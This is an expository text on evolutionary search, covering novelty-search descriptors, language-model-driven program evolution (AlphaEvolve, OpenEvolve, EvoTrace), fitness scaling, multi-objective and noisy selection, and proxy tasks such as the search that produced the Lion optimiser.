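Critics can object that novelty search still specifies what to look for, through the designer's choice of descriptor. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment, the descriptor was the robot's final position, and the task was to reach a particular position. Their walking experiment supports the objection more strongly. Two-legged robots had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible, and those from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. But the descriptor used squared distances from the start, so the difference between one and two metres counted as 3, while that between five and six metres counted as 11. Walking far was therefore the easiest way to gain novelty, and it was also the objective.

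The choice of descriptor can decide whether the search succeeds. Suppose the descriptor in the deceptive string problem is the first digit instead of the number of 1s. There are then only two cells, which soon hold the string of all 0s and the string with a single 1 at the front. Only the solution is better than the string in its cell, so MAP-Elites with single flips gets stuck. The number of 1s worked because it preserved the steps between the two peaks. Similarly, when Lehman and Stanley used distance to the goal as the descriptor in the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots on opposite sides of the goal counted as the same if they were equally far from it, so the search could overlook a useful new position.

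A designer needs to know less to choose a descriptor than to write a good fitness function, because they only have to decide which differences matter, not which direction is better. The descriptor can also be crude. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into a grid of 16 squares and recorded only the square in which the robot stopped. Novelty search still solved the maze, although it needed an average of 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as with exact positions. A designer who knew only that location mattered could have chosen this descriptor, whereas writing a fitness function that led the robot around the dead ends would have required knowing the route. In MAP-Elites, the designer also has to supply a fitness function, and any flaw in it affects which solution is kept in every cell.

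A descriptor can also be learned instead of designed by hand. Paolo's TAXONS algorithm trains an autoencoder on observations of what the robot did. This neural network compresses an image into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the image from them, and TAXONS uses those numbers as the descriptor. TAXONS worked in three simulated environments, but someone still had to decide when to capture the observation. Paolo then studied ways to encode everything the robot observed during a run, which removes that decision but leaves others, such as what the sensors record and how strongly to compress it.

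Compression can also preserve the wrong differences. Suppose a robot has to push a ball, and a camera records images of 64 by 64 pixels. The ball covers nine pixels, and a moving shadow covers 400. If the descriptor can hold only one position, the network can rebuild the image more accurately by encoding the shadow's position. Novelty search would then reward the robot for moving the shadow to new places, whether or not it ever touched the ball. A designer has to know that the ball matters to notice this mistake, and with that knowledge could have used the ball's position as the descriptor from the start.

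## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

A random change to a program's text usually stops it from running. Genetic programming avoids this by replacing whole branches of the program's syntax tree, but few random branches do anything useful. A language model can read a program and its score, then write a new version that runs and makes sense. Lehman, Gordon and colleagues proposed using language models as mutation operators in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) evolved short functions for mathematical problems, and its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), evolves whole files of code. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) credits FunSearch and AlphaEvolve with establishing the approach.

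Each candidate now takes at least one call to a language model, so a run produces far fewer of them. The *Hero Academy* planner made about 185,000 children in six seconds, whereas a typical run in Pelleriti and colleagues' data made about 100 programs with 134 model calls. With so few attempts, the result depends heavily on which programs the model tends to write.

### One iteration of AlphaEvolve

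Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, but OpenEvolve is an open-source engine that resembles it. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. Their account gives figures for each step of an iteration:

1. **Draw parents.** Each island has a MAP-Elites archive, whose cells group programs by length and by how much their code differs from other programs. The engine draws a parent from one island, favouring recent programs with high fitness.
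2. **Write the prompt.** It contains a description of the task, the full parent program and three to five other programs from the archive, chosen for high fitness or for being unusual.
3. **Edit the program.** The model answers with a diff, which lists passages to replace and their replacements. The engine applies it to the parent. Markers in the file show which part the model is supposed to change.
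4. **Evaluate in stages.** The evaluator first checks that the program is valid code. It then runs a small sample of the benchmark, such as 2%, and only 30% to 40% of programs score high enough to continue. Those take a larger test.
5. **Store the result.** The program competes for its cell in the archive, and islands exchange programs from time to time.

In one long run, about 12% of the model's edits reached the archive. The researchers estimate that staged evaluation used about an eighth of the computation needed to test every candidate in full.

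Google reports that a data-centre scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also reports that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix multiplication routine 23% faster on average, which shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%. Google confirmed the scheduling result with measurements after deployment, but outsiders can't check any of these figures. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) applied AlphaEvolve to compilers, the programs that translate code for a processor.

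Two other systems change parts of this loop. ShinkaEvolve tries to find good programs with fewer evaluations by rejecting children that are too similar to existing programs and choosing among several language models. GEPA has a model write down lessons from earlier attempts in ordinary language, and these lessons guide the next mutation. Its selection is also strict, and it accepted only 429 of 2,137 programs in Pelleriti and colleagues' data.

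### Mutation without selection

Programs in a population can become alike because of selection, genetic drift or the mutations themselves. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, isolated the mutations by removing the population and the fitness function. They gave a language model one program, asked for a variant, then gave it that variant and asked again, for 300 steps. They accepted every valid variant, so any loss of variety had to come from how the model produced its variants.

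The programs control an agent on a grid. For example, one program makes the agent turn left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise move forward, then turn right until it faces a resource. Gurkan and colleagues compared both the complete programs and their skeletons, which keep the loops, conditions and overall shape but ignore which sensors, directions and actions the programs use. With four sensors, three directions and four actions to choose from, 9,216 programs share this example's skeleton.

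The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with 50 versions of the instruction and three starting programs, making 150 chains in total. The median chain visited only about ten skeletons, and 87% of chains visited fewer than 20. That means over 93% of the mutations in those chains led back to a skeleton that had already appeared.

Gurkan and colleagues ran another 150 chains from the same starting programs with classical mutation, which replaces a random branch with a random new one. These chains visited about 143 skeletons each, so they also returned to known skeletons about half the time, but they kept finding new ones. The language was therefore large enough to allow more variety.

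The researchers then repeated four of the instructions 30 times each from one starting program. The table gives the average number of distinct programs and skeletons per chain.

| Instruction to the model | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
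| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical mutation (from the main experiment) | about 270 | about 143 |

Three of these instructions call for small changes, so the model often kept the same skeleton, as expected. But small changes alone don't explain why it returned to the same complete programs. In the example above, there are 19 ways to swap one sensor, direction or action for another, so a random swap would undo the previous one only one time in 19. Yet one of the model's chains alternated between two programs for most of its 300 steps.

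The first instruction did about as well as classical mutation, so a suitable prompt can prevent the problem. But it is hard to predict which wording will work. Only a few of the 50 instructions led to sustained exploration, and instructions with similar meanings sometimes had very different effects. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running chains without selection to test a prompt before using it in a search.

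Variety also depends on the model. Each model was run once with each of the four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with one skeleton in a run, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety for both models tested with and without it. Newer models may therefore repeat themselves less, but one run per model and instruction is weak evidence for ranking them.

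The toy language also limits what the experiment can show about ordinary programming. Models have seen far more Python than this language, which could either widen the range of programs they write or strengthen their preference for familiar ones. The researchers compared only the structure of programs, though two programs with the same structure can behave very differently. The model saw only the current program and the rules of the language. AlphaEvolve's prompts also include other programs from the archive, which might help the model escape a loop or give it more examples to imitate.

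### Old lines in new programs

Pelleriti and colleagues found repetition in complete searches that used ordinary programming languages and selection. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs of 100 iterations each, covering five language models and four search systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, which adapts its own search strategy during a run. The tasks were six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++.

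For each line of code that an edit added, the researchers checked whether an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted it. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had been deleted before, typically five iterations earlier. In one run, the model changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The old value came back within five iterations, disappeared, and came back again.

The 30% overstates how much code returned unchanged. The main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to the appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ in numbers, comments or spacing. The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs, though some increase is expected because the list of deleted lines can only grow. Without a comparable figure for human programmers, it is also unclear how much repetition is too much. Still, the pattern appeared with all four systems and all five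 models, so it doesn't depend on one faulty design.

Changing numerical settings was the most common type of edit. Edits that made a program more efficient or replaced its core algorithm were rarer, but their odds of improving the score were about 1.6 times as high. To test how much tuning could achieve alone, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numerical settings. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting based on earlier results, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the final result of the whole run. In one case, tuning raised a mid-run program's score to 0.886, while the full run had ended at 0.521.

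The final best program was a median of only six edits from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that runs spend most of their budget on dead branches. However, short lines of descent are normal when a search draws parents from an archive. If each new program's parent were chosen at random from all earlier programs, the hundredth new program would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, edits from the start on average. So the short lineages don't show that language models waste more of their budget than other mutation operators.

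The researchers also tested whether breakthroughs depended on a lucky answer from the model. They took 36 programs that had set a new best score in their runs and sent each one's prompt to a model ten more times. The new answers almost always ran but were almost never the same program, and their median score was 76% of the original. Pelleriti and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains are broadly reproducible. But the parent program may have scored nearly as high as the original, in which case a new program at 76% would be worse than the parent.

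Some improvements disappeared on new test cases, so a higher score during the search was an unreliable sign that a program had become better at the problem. The contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which the contest uses for final judging. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored 30 runs on the private tests. Nine had lost rating points since the start of the run even though their public scores had risen, and most of the others hadn't changed. Six of the nine losses were smaller than 70 points, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995. The loss of 1,610 came from ShinkaEvolve, on a problem where OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

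### Novelty and steady improvement

Language models can repeat themselves, but in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no advantage in choosing models that produce more novel candidates. They ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks, which included finding short routes between cities, improving prompts, discovering equations and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each model ran twice on each task, for 30 generations of ten children. They measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate, and found no significant relation between average novelty and the final score.

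They also counted breakthroughs, meaning improvements to the best score so far. The rate of breakthroughs explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as a model's ability to solve the task without evolution did. Some of this relationship is expected, because all runs on a task started from the same population and could only improve on the starting score through breakthroughs. A run with many breakthroughs almost had to end with a good score, unless each one was tiny.

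A second measure, the local refinement rate, comes closer to the model's own contribution. It is the share of valid children that score higher than the parents shown in the prompt. A statistical model based on unaided ability and the average distance between parent and child explained 20% of the variation in final scores, and adding the refinement rate raised this to 37%. Adding it also removed almost all of the apparent harm from larger changes. Large changes probably did worse because they less often improved on the parent.

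Zhang and colleagues then ran an experiment that paired models that solved a task about equally well without evolution but differed in how often they improved on parents. The model that did so less often wrote some of the children. On a 60-city route problem and a packing problem, final scores fell steadily as that model's share of the children increased. The effect was weaker and less consistent for prompt optimization. The experiment supports the claim that better refinement raises final scores, but replacing one model with another also changes other things, such as how the model reasons.

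Novelty did increase the chance of a breakthrough when the candidates in a generation were close together, but not when they were widely scattered. On the 60-city problem, Mistral-7B, a small model, started at about the same level as Gemini 1.5 Pro and kept producing novel routes, but these were widely scattered and did not lead to better ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro gradually concentrated on a smaller region and kept improving.

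### Repetition is not refinement

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a search can benefit from fewer repeats without benefiting from larger changes. A candidate can have low novelty because it varies an earlier one slightly or because it repeats one exactly. A small variation can improve the best score, but an exact repeat of a program already tested can't, unless the program's score varies by chance. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates from each generation's children, so their study mostly compares small new steps with large ones. Gurkan and colleagues and Pelleriti and colleagues found many steps that returned to something old.

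The studies also measured different things. Gurkan and colleagues compared the structure of code, while Zhang and colleagues compared routes, the meaning of prompts and the outputs of programs. A model could keep a program's structure and still produce steady improvements by changing what goes into it, or it could rewrite the structure without changing what the program does.

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing and training models for reliable refinement, while Gurkan and colleagues suggest adding mechanisms that preserve variety. Which advice is better probably depends on the fitness landscape. A route between cities can often be improved one small change at a time, but on a deceptive landscape, a model that refines reliably will probably get stuck.

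Zhang and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to reveal the benefits of novelty on such landscapes, because it drew parents only from the best fifth of the population and discarded the lowest-scoring candidates when the population was full. A promising new approach with a poor initial score had little chance of being developed, whereas MAP-Elites might have kept it. The experiment also used older language models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

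### Clearing the prompt and going back

In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to make searches less likely to get stuck. They noticed that runs without early success rarely recovered, and suspected that a prompt full of failed attempts leads the model to propose similar ones. PACEvolve therefore groups experiments under general ideas, summarises long histories and removes ideas that keep failing. It stores the failures separately so that the model doesn't try them again. If a proposed idea differs from an existing one only in details, the system treats it as a refinement.

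PACEvolve also goes back to an earlier state when progress slows. Suppose the aim is to reduce an error to r. If the best error falls from s to s′, the relative progress is

R = (s − s′) / (s − r),

which is the share of the remaining gap that the improvement closes. Reducing an error from 8 to 6 with a target of 0 gives R = 0.25, and so does reducing it from 0.08 to 0.06. The system keeps a running average of this value,

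m′ = βm + (1 − β)R,

where β controls how slowly the average forgets earlier progress. With β = 0.9, an average of 0.1 falls below 0.01 after 22 iterations without improvement. Once the average drops below a chosen threshold, the island either returns to an earlier state and forgets what came after it, or takes material from another island. It prefers another island that has made more progress. If no island is ahead, it tends to go back.

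The researchers tested PACEvolve on finding an equation for the motion of an oscillator. Each method had ten runs of 1,000 iterations. The table gives the logarithm of the error, so a score one point lower means an error ten times smaller.

| Method | Best run | Mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACEvolve, two islands | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
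| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |

With two islands, the typical error was about a fifth of OpenEvolve's, but results varied so much that ten runs don't settle the comparison. The difference in means is 0.71, and its standard error, judging from the best and worst runs, is roughly 0.5. The advantage of two islands over one is even smaller and could easily be due to chance.

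Adding history management first improved the average and the best runs, but the worst runs still made little progress. Adding backtracking after stagnation eliminated these weak runs but slightly hurt the best ones, because it took evaluations away from ideas that were working. Letting islands share material then improved the average again.

PACEvolve also did well on GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. With two islands, it matched or beat OpenEvolve on 15 of 16 kernels and ShinkaEvolve on 14, though each method had only one run per kernel. It also reduced the time needed to train a small language model from 142.8 to 140.2 seconds. People had already cut that time from about 2,700 seconds, so further gains were hard to find. The training test didn't compare PACEvolve with another method, so it shows that PACEvolve can improve well-optimised code, but not that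 protecting variety caused the improvement.

*VendiEvolve* addresses variety more directly. It measures the diversity of the whole population to detect collapse, and keeps programs with different meanings in the prompts for later mutations. Its name presumably refers to the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set. For ten programs, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 10 if they are completely dissimilar. VendiEvolve improved the final results on packing circles, which suggests that variety can help on a task with a clear numerical score. It also preserved useful intermediate designs when generating 3D objects.

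### When more diversity was not enough

The usual ways to increase diversity can fail if the model writing the mutations never proposes the right ingredient, as Poudel and colleagues' search shows. Their search evolved programs that choose which tokens to keep in a language model's KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read and can take up more memory than the model itself. Each program scores the tokens by importance and keeps those with the highest scores. The search began with a program that combined five measures of importance, but the code gave the model writing the mutations access to 17, including three that together make a much better scoring rule.

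In the first run, the evaluator discarded 83% of the cache and tested how well the model could still answer questions about long texts. After 500 iterations, the best program combined three of the original five measures and scored 73.4. An existing hand-designed method scored 85.1, and the better rule scored 91.2. The search never tried any of the measures in that rule.

The researchers then ran the search four more times from the same program, again with 500 iterations each. They increased the number of islands from three to nine or twelve and the population from 200 to 400 or 600, and had islands exchange programs more often. In three runs, they also raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. None of the evolved programs used any of the three better measures. Two runs ended with scores of 28.9 and 20.6. Excluding programs that exploited a flaw in the evaluator,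 the best score was 73.6, almost the same as before.

Islands can protect a useful difference only after it has appeared. All of these islands started from the same program and used the same language model, so they probably tended to miss the same ideas. If the model never proposed one of the better measures in about 2,500 independent edits, its chance of doing so was probably less than one in 800 per edit. These runs used a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 that could run on local hardware, so a stronger model might have done better.

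Staged evaluation can make such gaps harder to cross. In another experiment, the search started from a program that used a single measure. After 500 iterations, its best candidate scored 6.2, but it needed 45 to pass the benchmark's first test. This test removes weak programs before MAP-Elites can keep them as steps towards better ones.

Changing the starting program had more effect than changing the diversity settings. When the researchers rewrote it so that the three better measures appeared in the code the model was editing, a run of 500 iterations used one of them and scored 90.1. A longer run briefly found a program that used all three. The published rule came from a starting program that already used all three and scored about 91.2. Evolution adjusted their weights, which added about 0.2 points.

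## How does the definition of fitness change what is found?

When mutation produces a good candidate, the search keeps it only if it scores high enough. A fitness function can distort this choice even if it has no exploitable flaw. Two designers who agree on which candidate is best may still get different results if they scale the scores differently, weight several goals differently, or measure fitness with different amounts of noise.

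### Scale

With roulette-wheel selection, also called fitness-proportional selection, two candidates with scores of 1 and 2 have chances of 1/3 and 2/3 of becoming a parent. If the designer adds 1,000 to both scores, the chances become 49.98% and 50.02%, and selection is almost random. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 instead would leave the chances at 1/3 and 2/3.

In the earlier five-digit example, fitness was the square of the number, and 11000 took up 49.2% of the wheel. If fitness were the number itself, the four strings would rank in the same order, but the share of 11000 would drop to 37.5%. With the tenth power, it would rise to 91%. The choice of formula therefore controls how greedy the search is, even when the best string is the same under every formula.

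Selection also weakens during a run as the scores grow. A one-point lead doubles a candidate's chances of selection when the scores are 1 and 2, but raises them by only 1% when the scores are 100 and 101.

Tournaments and other rank-based methods are unaffected by this, because adding a constant or squaring positive scores leaves their order unchanged. But this holds only for changes to the final score. Suppose one policy scores 5 in every run and another scores 0 or 9 with equal chance. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If the designer squares each run's score before averaging, the second has the higher average, 40.5 against 25, and a tournament will favour it.

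### Failing at an easy problem

Poor scaling can make a search fail on a problem with no local optima. In OneMax, a string's fitness is its number of 1s. A search that flips one random digit at a time and keeps improvements solves a 100-digit OneMax problem in about 450 tries.

Neumann, Oliveto and Witt (2009), in *Theoretical Analysis of Fitness-Proportional Selection*, studied a simple genetic algorithm without crossover on the same problem. The algorithm picks parents with a roulette wheel, flips each digit with probability 1/n, where n is the length of the string, and replaces all parents with their children. They proved that it almost certainly needs time nearly exponential in n to find a string with more than 99.7% 1s. A larger population doesn't help if its size stays polynomial in n.

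Random strings already have about n/2 1s and the best possible string has n, so the best string in the population is never more than about twice as fit as the worst. It therefore gets at most about two copies per generation. Mutation leaves only 37% of copies unchanged, so two copies yield about 0.73 unchanged copies on average. Most of the altered copies are worse, because a string near the optimum has few 0s left to correct. As a result, the population loses its best strings faster than selection can replace them.

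The proof gives a string with i ones a weight of 8ⁱ, so the best strings dominate the population's total. Once at least 99.5% of a parent's digits are 1s, the expected weight of its child is at most 0.48 times the parent's. Even with two children per parent, the total weight shrinks by about 4% per generation. The same limit applies to any fitness function whose highest value is at most twice its lowest, so adding a large constant to the scores can spoil the search on other problems too.

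Changing the scale fixes the problem. If g is the number of 1s and μ is the population size, the new fitness is

f = (μ − 1)ᵍ.

In a population of 101, each additional 1 multiplies a string's fitness by 100. The best string then has at least a 50% chance of being chosen in each selection, even if the other 100 strings each have only one fewer 1. With this fitness function, the same algorithm solves OneMax in an expected time proportional to μn, if μ is at least a suitable multiple of log n. On a landscape with local optima, such strong selection could cause premature convergence.

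Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2019), in *Runtime Analysis of Fitness-Proportionate Selection on Linear Functions*, extended the negative result to all linear functions, which add up a fixed weight for each digit. Their proof covers populations larger than n², where n is the number of digits, and mutation rates above ln 2 (about 0.69) flips per child. At that rate, half of all copies survive unchanged. They also proved that a much lower mutation rate, on the order of 1/n² per digit, makes the search efficient if the population is large enough and the weights aren't too large. With 100 digits and a rate of 1/n², about 99% of copies survive unchanged, so a small selection advantage is enough.

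The evidence is weaker for algorithms with crossover. *On the Analysis of the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2012) proves that they also need exponential time on OneMax, but only for populations smaller than about n^(1/8), where n is the string length. The proof therefore covers a population of ten only if the strings have at least 100 million digits. *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (2020) proves that the version without crossover needs exponential time to reach even 97.1% 1s, whatever the population size.

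### Sparse and shaped fitness

Sparse fitness rewards only success, as in the earlier combination lock example. If a door opens only after a particular sequence of ten actions, with five options for each, finding that sequence takes about 9.8 million random tries.

Shaped fitness also rewards partial progress. If a plan scores one point for each correct action before its first mistake, a search can change one random action at a time and keep any change that doesn't lower the score. This search needs only about 320 tries on average to find the full plan. But the designer has to know what counts as progress. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, shaping fitness by distance to the goal led the robots into dead ends.

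Shaping can also change which candidate scores highest. Suppose each of ten steps earns one point, and finishing the task earns a bonus of b. One policy finishes in half its runs and fails at the first step in the others, so it averages 5 + b/2. Another always completes nine steps but never finishes, so it averages 9. If b is less than 8, the policy that never finishes scores higher.

A designer can avoid this by ranking policies by how often they finish and using partial progress only to break ties. While no policy finishes, all are tied, so partial progress guides the search. Once one finishes, it ranks above all those that don't, however much partial progress they make.

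### Several goals at once

Designers often combine several goals by giving each a weight and adding up the weighted scores. Suppose three programs have these scores out of 10:

| Program | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

If the weights for speed and accuracy are w and 1 − w, A scores 1 + 9w, B scores 10 − 9w and C always scores 5. Whatever the weights, at least one of A and B scores 5.5 or more, so C never has the highest score. Yet neither A nor B beats C on both goals, and many users would prefer C to A, which is fast but nearly always wrong.

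On a graph of speed against accuracy, C lies below the straight line from A to B. A weighted sum can't select any candidate below that line, whatever the weights. If C scored 6 on both goals, it would lie above the line and win when the weight for speed was between 44% and 56%.

Some other formulas select the original C, such as choosing the fastest program with an accuracy of at least 4, or the program with the highest product of the two scores. Each formula reflects a different judgement about how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed.

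The choice of units also affects which candidate wins. If the designer gives both goals equal weight but measures speed on a scale from 0 to 100, A wins easily. Rank-based selection doesn't prevent this, because the change of units has already changed the order of the sums.

Pareto selection does not require weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The search first favours the candidates that nobody dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on. It usually breaks ties in favour of candidates that are far from the others, so the population covers a range of trade-offs. A, B and C would all be in the first group, and the designer could choose among them after seeing what is possible.

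This method becomes less effective as the number of goals grows, because a candidate scored on many goals usually beats each rival on at least one. The table shows this effect in a population of 100, assuming that scores on different goals are random and independent.

| Goals | Chance that one given candidate dominates another | Candidates that nobody dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14 |
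| 5 | 3.1% | 44 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 94 |

With ten goals, nearly the whole population is in the first group, so selection depends mostly on the tie-breaking rule. That rule favors programs that differ from the others, including those that are terrible in unusual ways. The problem is worse when goals conflict than when they tend to improve together. Designers can turn some goals into minimum requirements or combine closely related ones, but then they have to choose thresholds and weights again.

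### Selecting on noise

Like errors in a learned simulator, chance variation in scores makes the search favour candidates that look better than they are. Suppose a search evaluates 100 agent scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that arranges a series of calls to a language model to answer a question, for instance by asking for a draft and then a correction. All 100 scaffolds are equally good, and each is right in 50% of cases. The evaluator scores each one on 90 independent yes-or-no trials, so the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is

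√(0.5 × 0.5 / 90) = 5.3 percentage points.

The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The apparent winner's measured accuracy is therefore about 63%, which is about 13 points above its true accuracy.

If the scaffolds do differ, noise also makes the search choose worse ones. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 100 is then about 5 points better than average. With 90 trials each, the winner looks about 14 points better than average, but its true advantage is only about 1.8 points. With 900 trials each, its true advantage rises to about 3.9 points.

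An archive can keep a mediocre candidate permanently because of one lucky score. If the candidate enters a MAP-Elites cell with that score, a better candidate has to beat it to replace the first. Scoring old candidates again would correct the error, but it uses evaluations that could have gone to new candidates.

### Scaffolds that lost to a vote

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this problem in real searches for scaffolds. The scaffolds used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to solve problems from the AIME mathematics competition. During the search, the evaluator ran each scaffold three times on the 30 problems from 2024, producing 90 answers per scaffold. The researchers then tested the chosen scaffolds on the problems from 2025.

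The experiments compared two evolutionary systems, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, with independent sampling, which drew 50 scaffolds from a language model and kept the best. They also tested majority voting, a hand-designed scaffold that asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The searches could use up to ten model calls per question, so voting over ten answers did not exceed their budget.

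All three searches chose scaffolds whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two sets of problems, and all did worse than majority voting on the 2025 problems. Majority voting lost only about 5 points, which probably reflects how much harder the 2025 problems were.

Luck can plausibly explain the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 runs per problem to reduce the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2025 to 0.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points with three runs. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5 points above its true accuracy. This gap is smaller than in the example with 100 scaffolds, partly because results vary less when a model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others.

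The researchers then ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on each problem. The accuracies on the 2024 problems were lower than those recorded during the searches, and the apparent lead of independent sampling over ShinkaEvolve disappeared. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had an estimated 49% chance of beating a run of the one found by independent sampling.

Testing every scaffold this thoroughly would be expensive, since a single evaluation typically costs $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues therefore propose an evaluation cascade, which tests scaffolds in stages, as OpenEvolve does. They estimate that giving a larger test to only the top 20% of scaffolds costs half as much as giving it to all of them.

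The second test should use fresh trials, because the scaffolds that reach it tend to have had lucky first scores. In the example of 100 equally good scaffolds, suppose the evaluator retests the top 20 on 900 new trials each and ignores their first scores. The winner's score is then about 3 points too high instead of 13. An accurate estimate of the winner's quality therefore needs a third set of trials.

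They also propose to choose the final scaffold by its probability of dominance, the chance that one run of it scores higher than one run of each of its rivals, with ties shared. (This is unrelated to dominance in Pareto selection.) With both changes, independent sampling produced a scaffold that beat all those chosen without them, and that performed about as well as the simple method of majority voting over ten answers. Since the researchers introduced both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

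The proposed switch from average accuracy to probability of dominance reduces noise, but it also changes the objective. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of one scaffold that always scores 20% and another that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses to the first 90% of the time. A user who runs a scaffold once and wants a dependable result should probably choose the first, while one who runs it thousands of times and counts correct answers should choose the second.

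More runs on the same problems can't show whether a candidate works well only on those problems. For example, the private-test losses in Pelleriti and colleagues' EvoTrace data became visible only on new test cases.

### Small tasks that stand in for large ones

Some candidates take so long to evaluate that the search has to score them on a smaller task, called a proxy. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used proxies to evolve an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. Training on their target tasks could take days on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each proxy trained a smaller model on less data and took at most 20 minutes on one older chip. The targets could be more than 10,000 times as large as the proxies.

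The search started from 1,000 copies of AdamW, a standard optimiser, written as a short program. In each cycle, it drew two programs, mutated the better one and removed the oldest program from the population. Mutations inserted, deleted or changed a single statement. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but evaluated only 20,000 to 30,000 because most of the others were equivalent to programs it had already scored.

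The researchers also tracked how the evolved programs performed on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At some point in a search, performance on the larger task began to fall while fitness on the proxy kept rising, which they call meta-overfitting. It began about 15% of the way through one search and 90% of the way through another. Across 50 searches, the later it began, the better the resulting optimisers tended to work on larger tasks.

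Chen and colleagues used what they call funnel selection to filter out programs that did well only on the proxy task. They tested promising programs on a task ten times larger than the proxy, then tested those that beat the standard optimiser on a task 100 times larger. Testing 200 programs at the first stage and 20 at the second would take as much compute as 4,000 proxy evaluations, far less than the search itself.

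A simple model shows why testing in stages helps. Suppose scores on the proxy and the target are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. Of 20,000 candidates, the one with the best proxy score is about 4 standard deviations above average on the proxy, but only about 2 on the target. If the designer could test the top 200 on the target, the best of them would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the overall average. In practice the later stages are also proxies, so the gain is smaller.

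The researchers then simplified one of the surviving programs, partly by hand, and named it Lion. If g is the gradient for one weight and m is a running average of past gradients, Lion computes

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g),

m′ = 0.99m + 0.01g,

and changes the weight w by −η(u + λw), where η is the step size and λ controls how strongly weights shrink towards zero. The sign function keeps only the direction, so apart from the shrinkage, every weight moves by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

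Lion transferred well to many of the larger tasks. It raised the accuracy of one image classifier by about 2 points and reached AdamW's final result on an image generation task in 2.3 times fewer steps. But its advantage was small or absent on several tasks with very large, high-quality datasets. Chen and colleagues trained language models with up to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and found no difference in text prediction between models trained with Lion and those trained with Adafactor, another standard optimiser. The Lion models did slightly better on other language tests, but the researchers consider text prediction the more reliable measure.

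These results show that an optimiser evolved on 20-minute tasks can work on much larger ones, though the funnel and the manual simplification helped. They don't show that other evolved optimisers will transfer as well. In the same study, image classifiers trained with PowerSign and AddSign, two optimisers from an earlier automated search, were less accurate than those trained with AdamW.

Later work has tried to make the proxies more representative. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) scores each candidate on several datasets and network designs, and reports improvements over Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, on image tasks. This discourages optimisers that suit only one task, but if all the tasks are small, the search can still favour rules that work only at small scale. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, treats transfer to full-scale training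 as an open question. It argues that transfer depends on whether the proxies match the full-scale run's gradients, scale and hardware limits, and recommends testing across model sizes.

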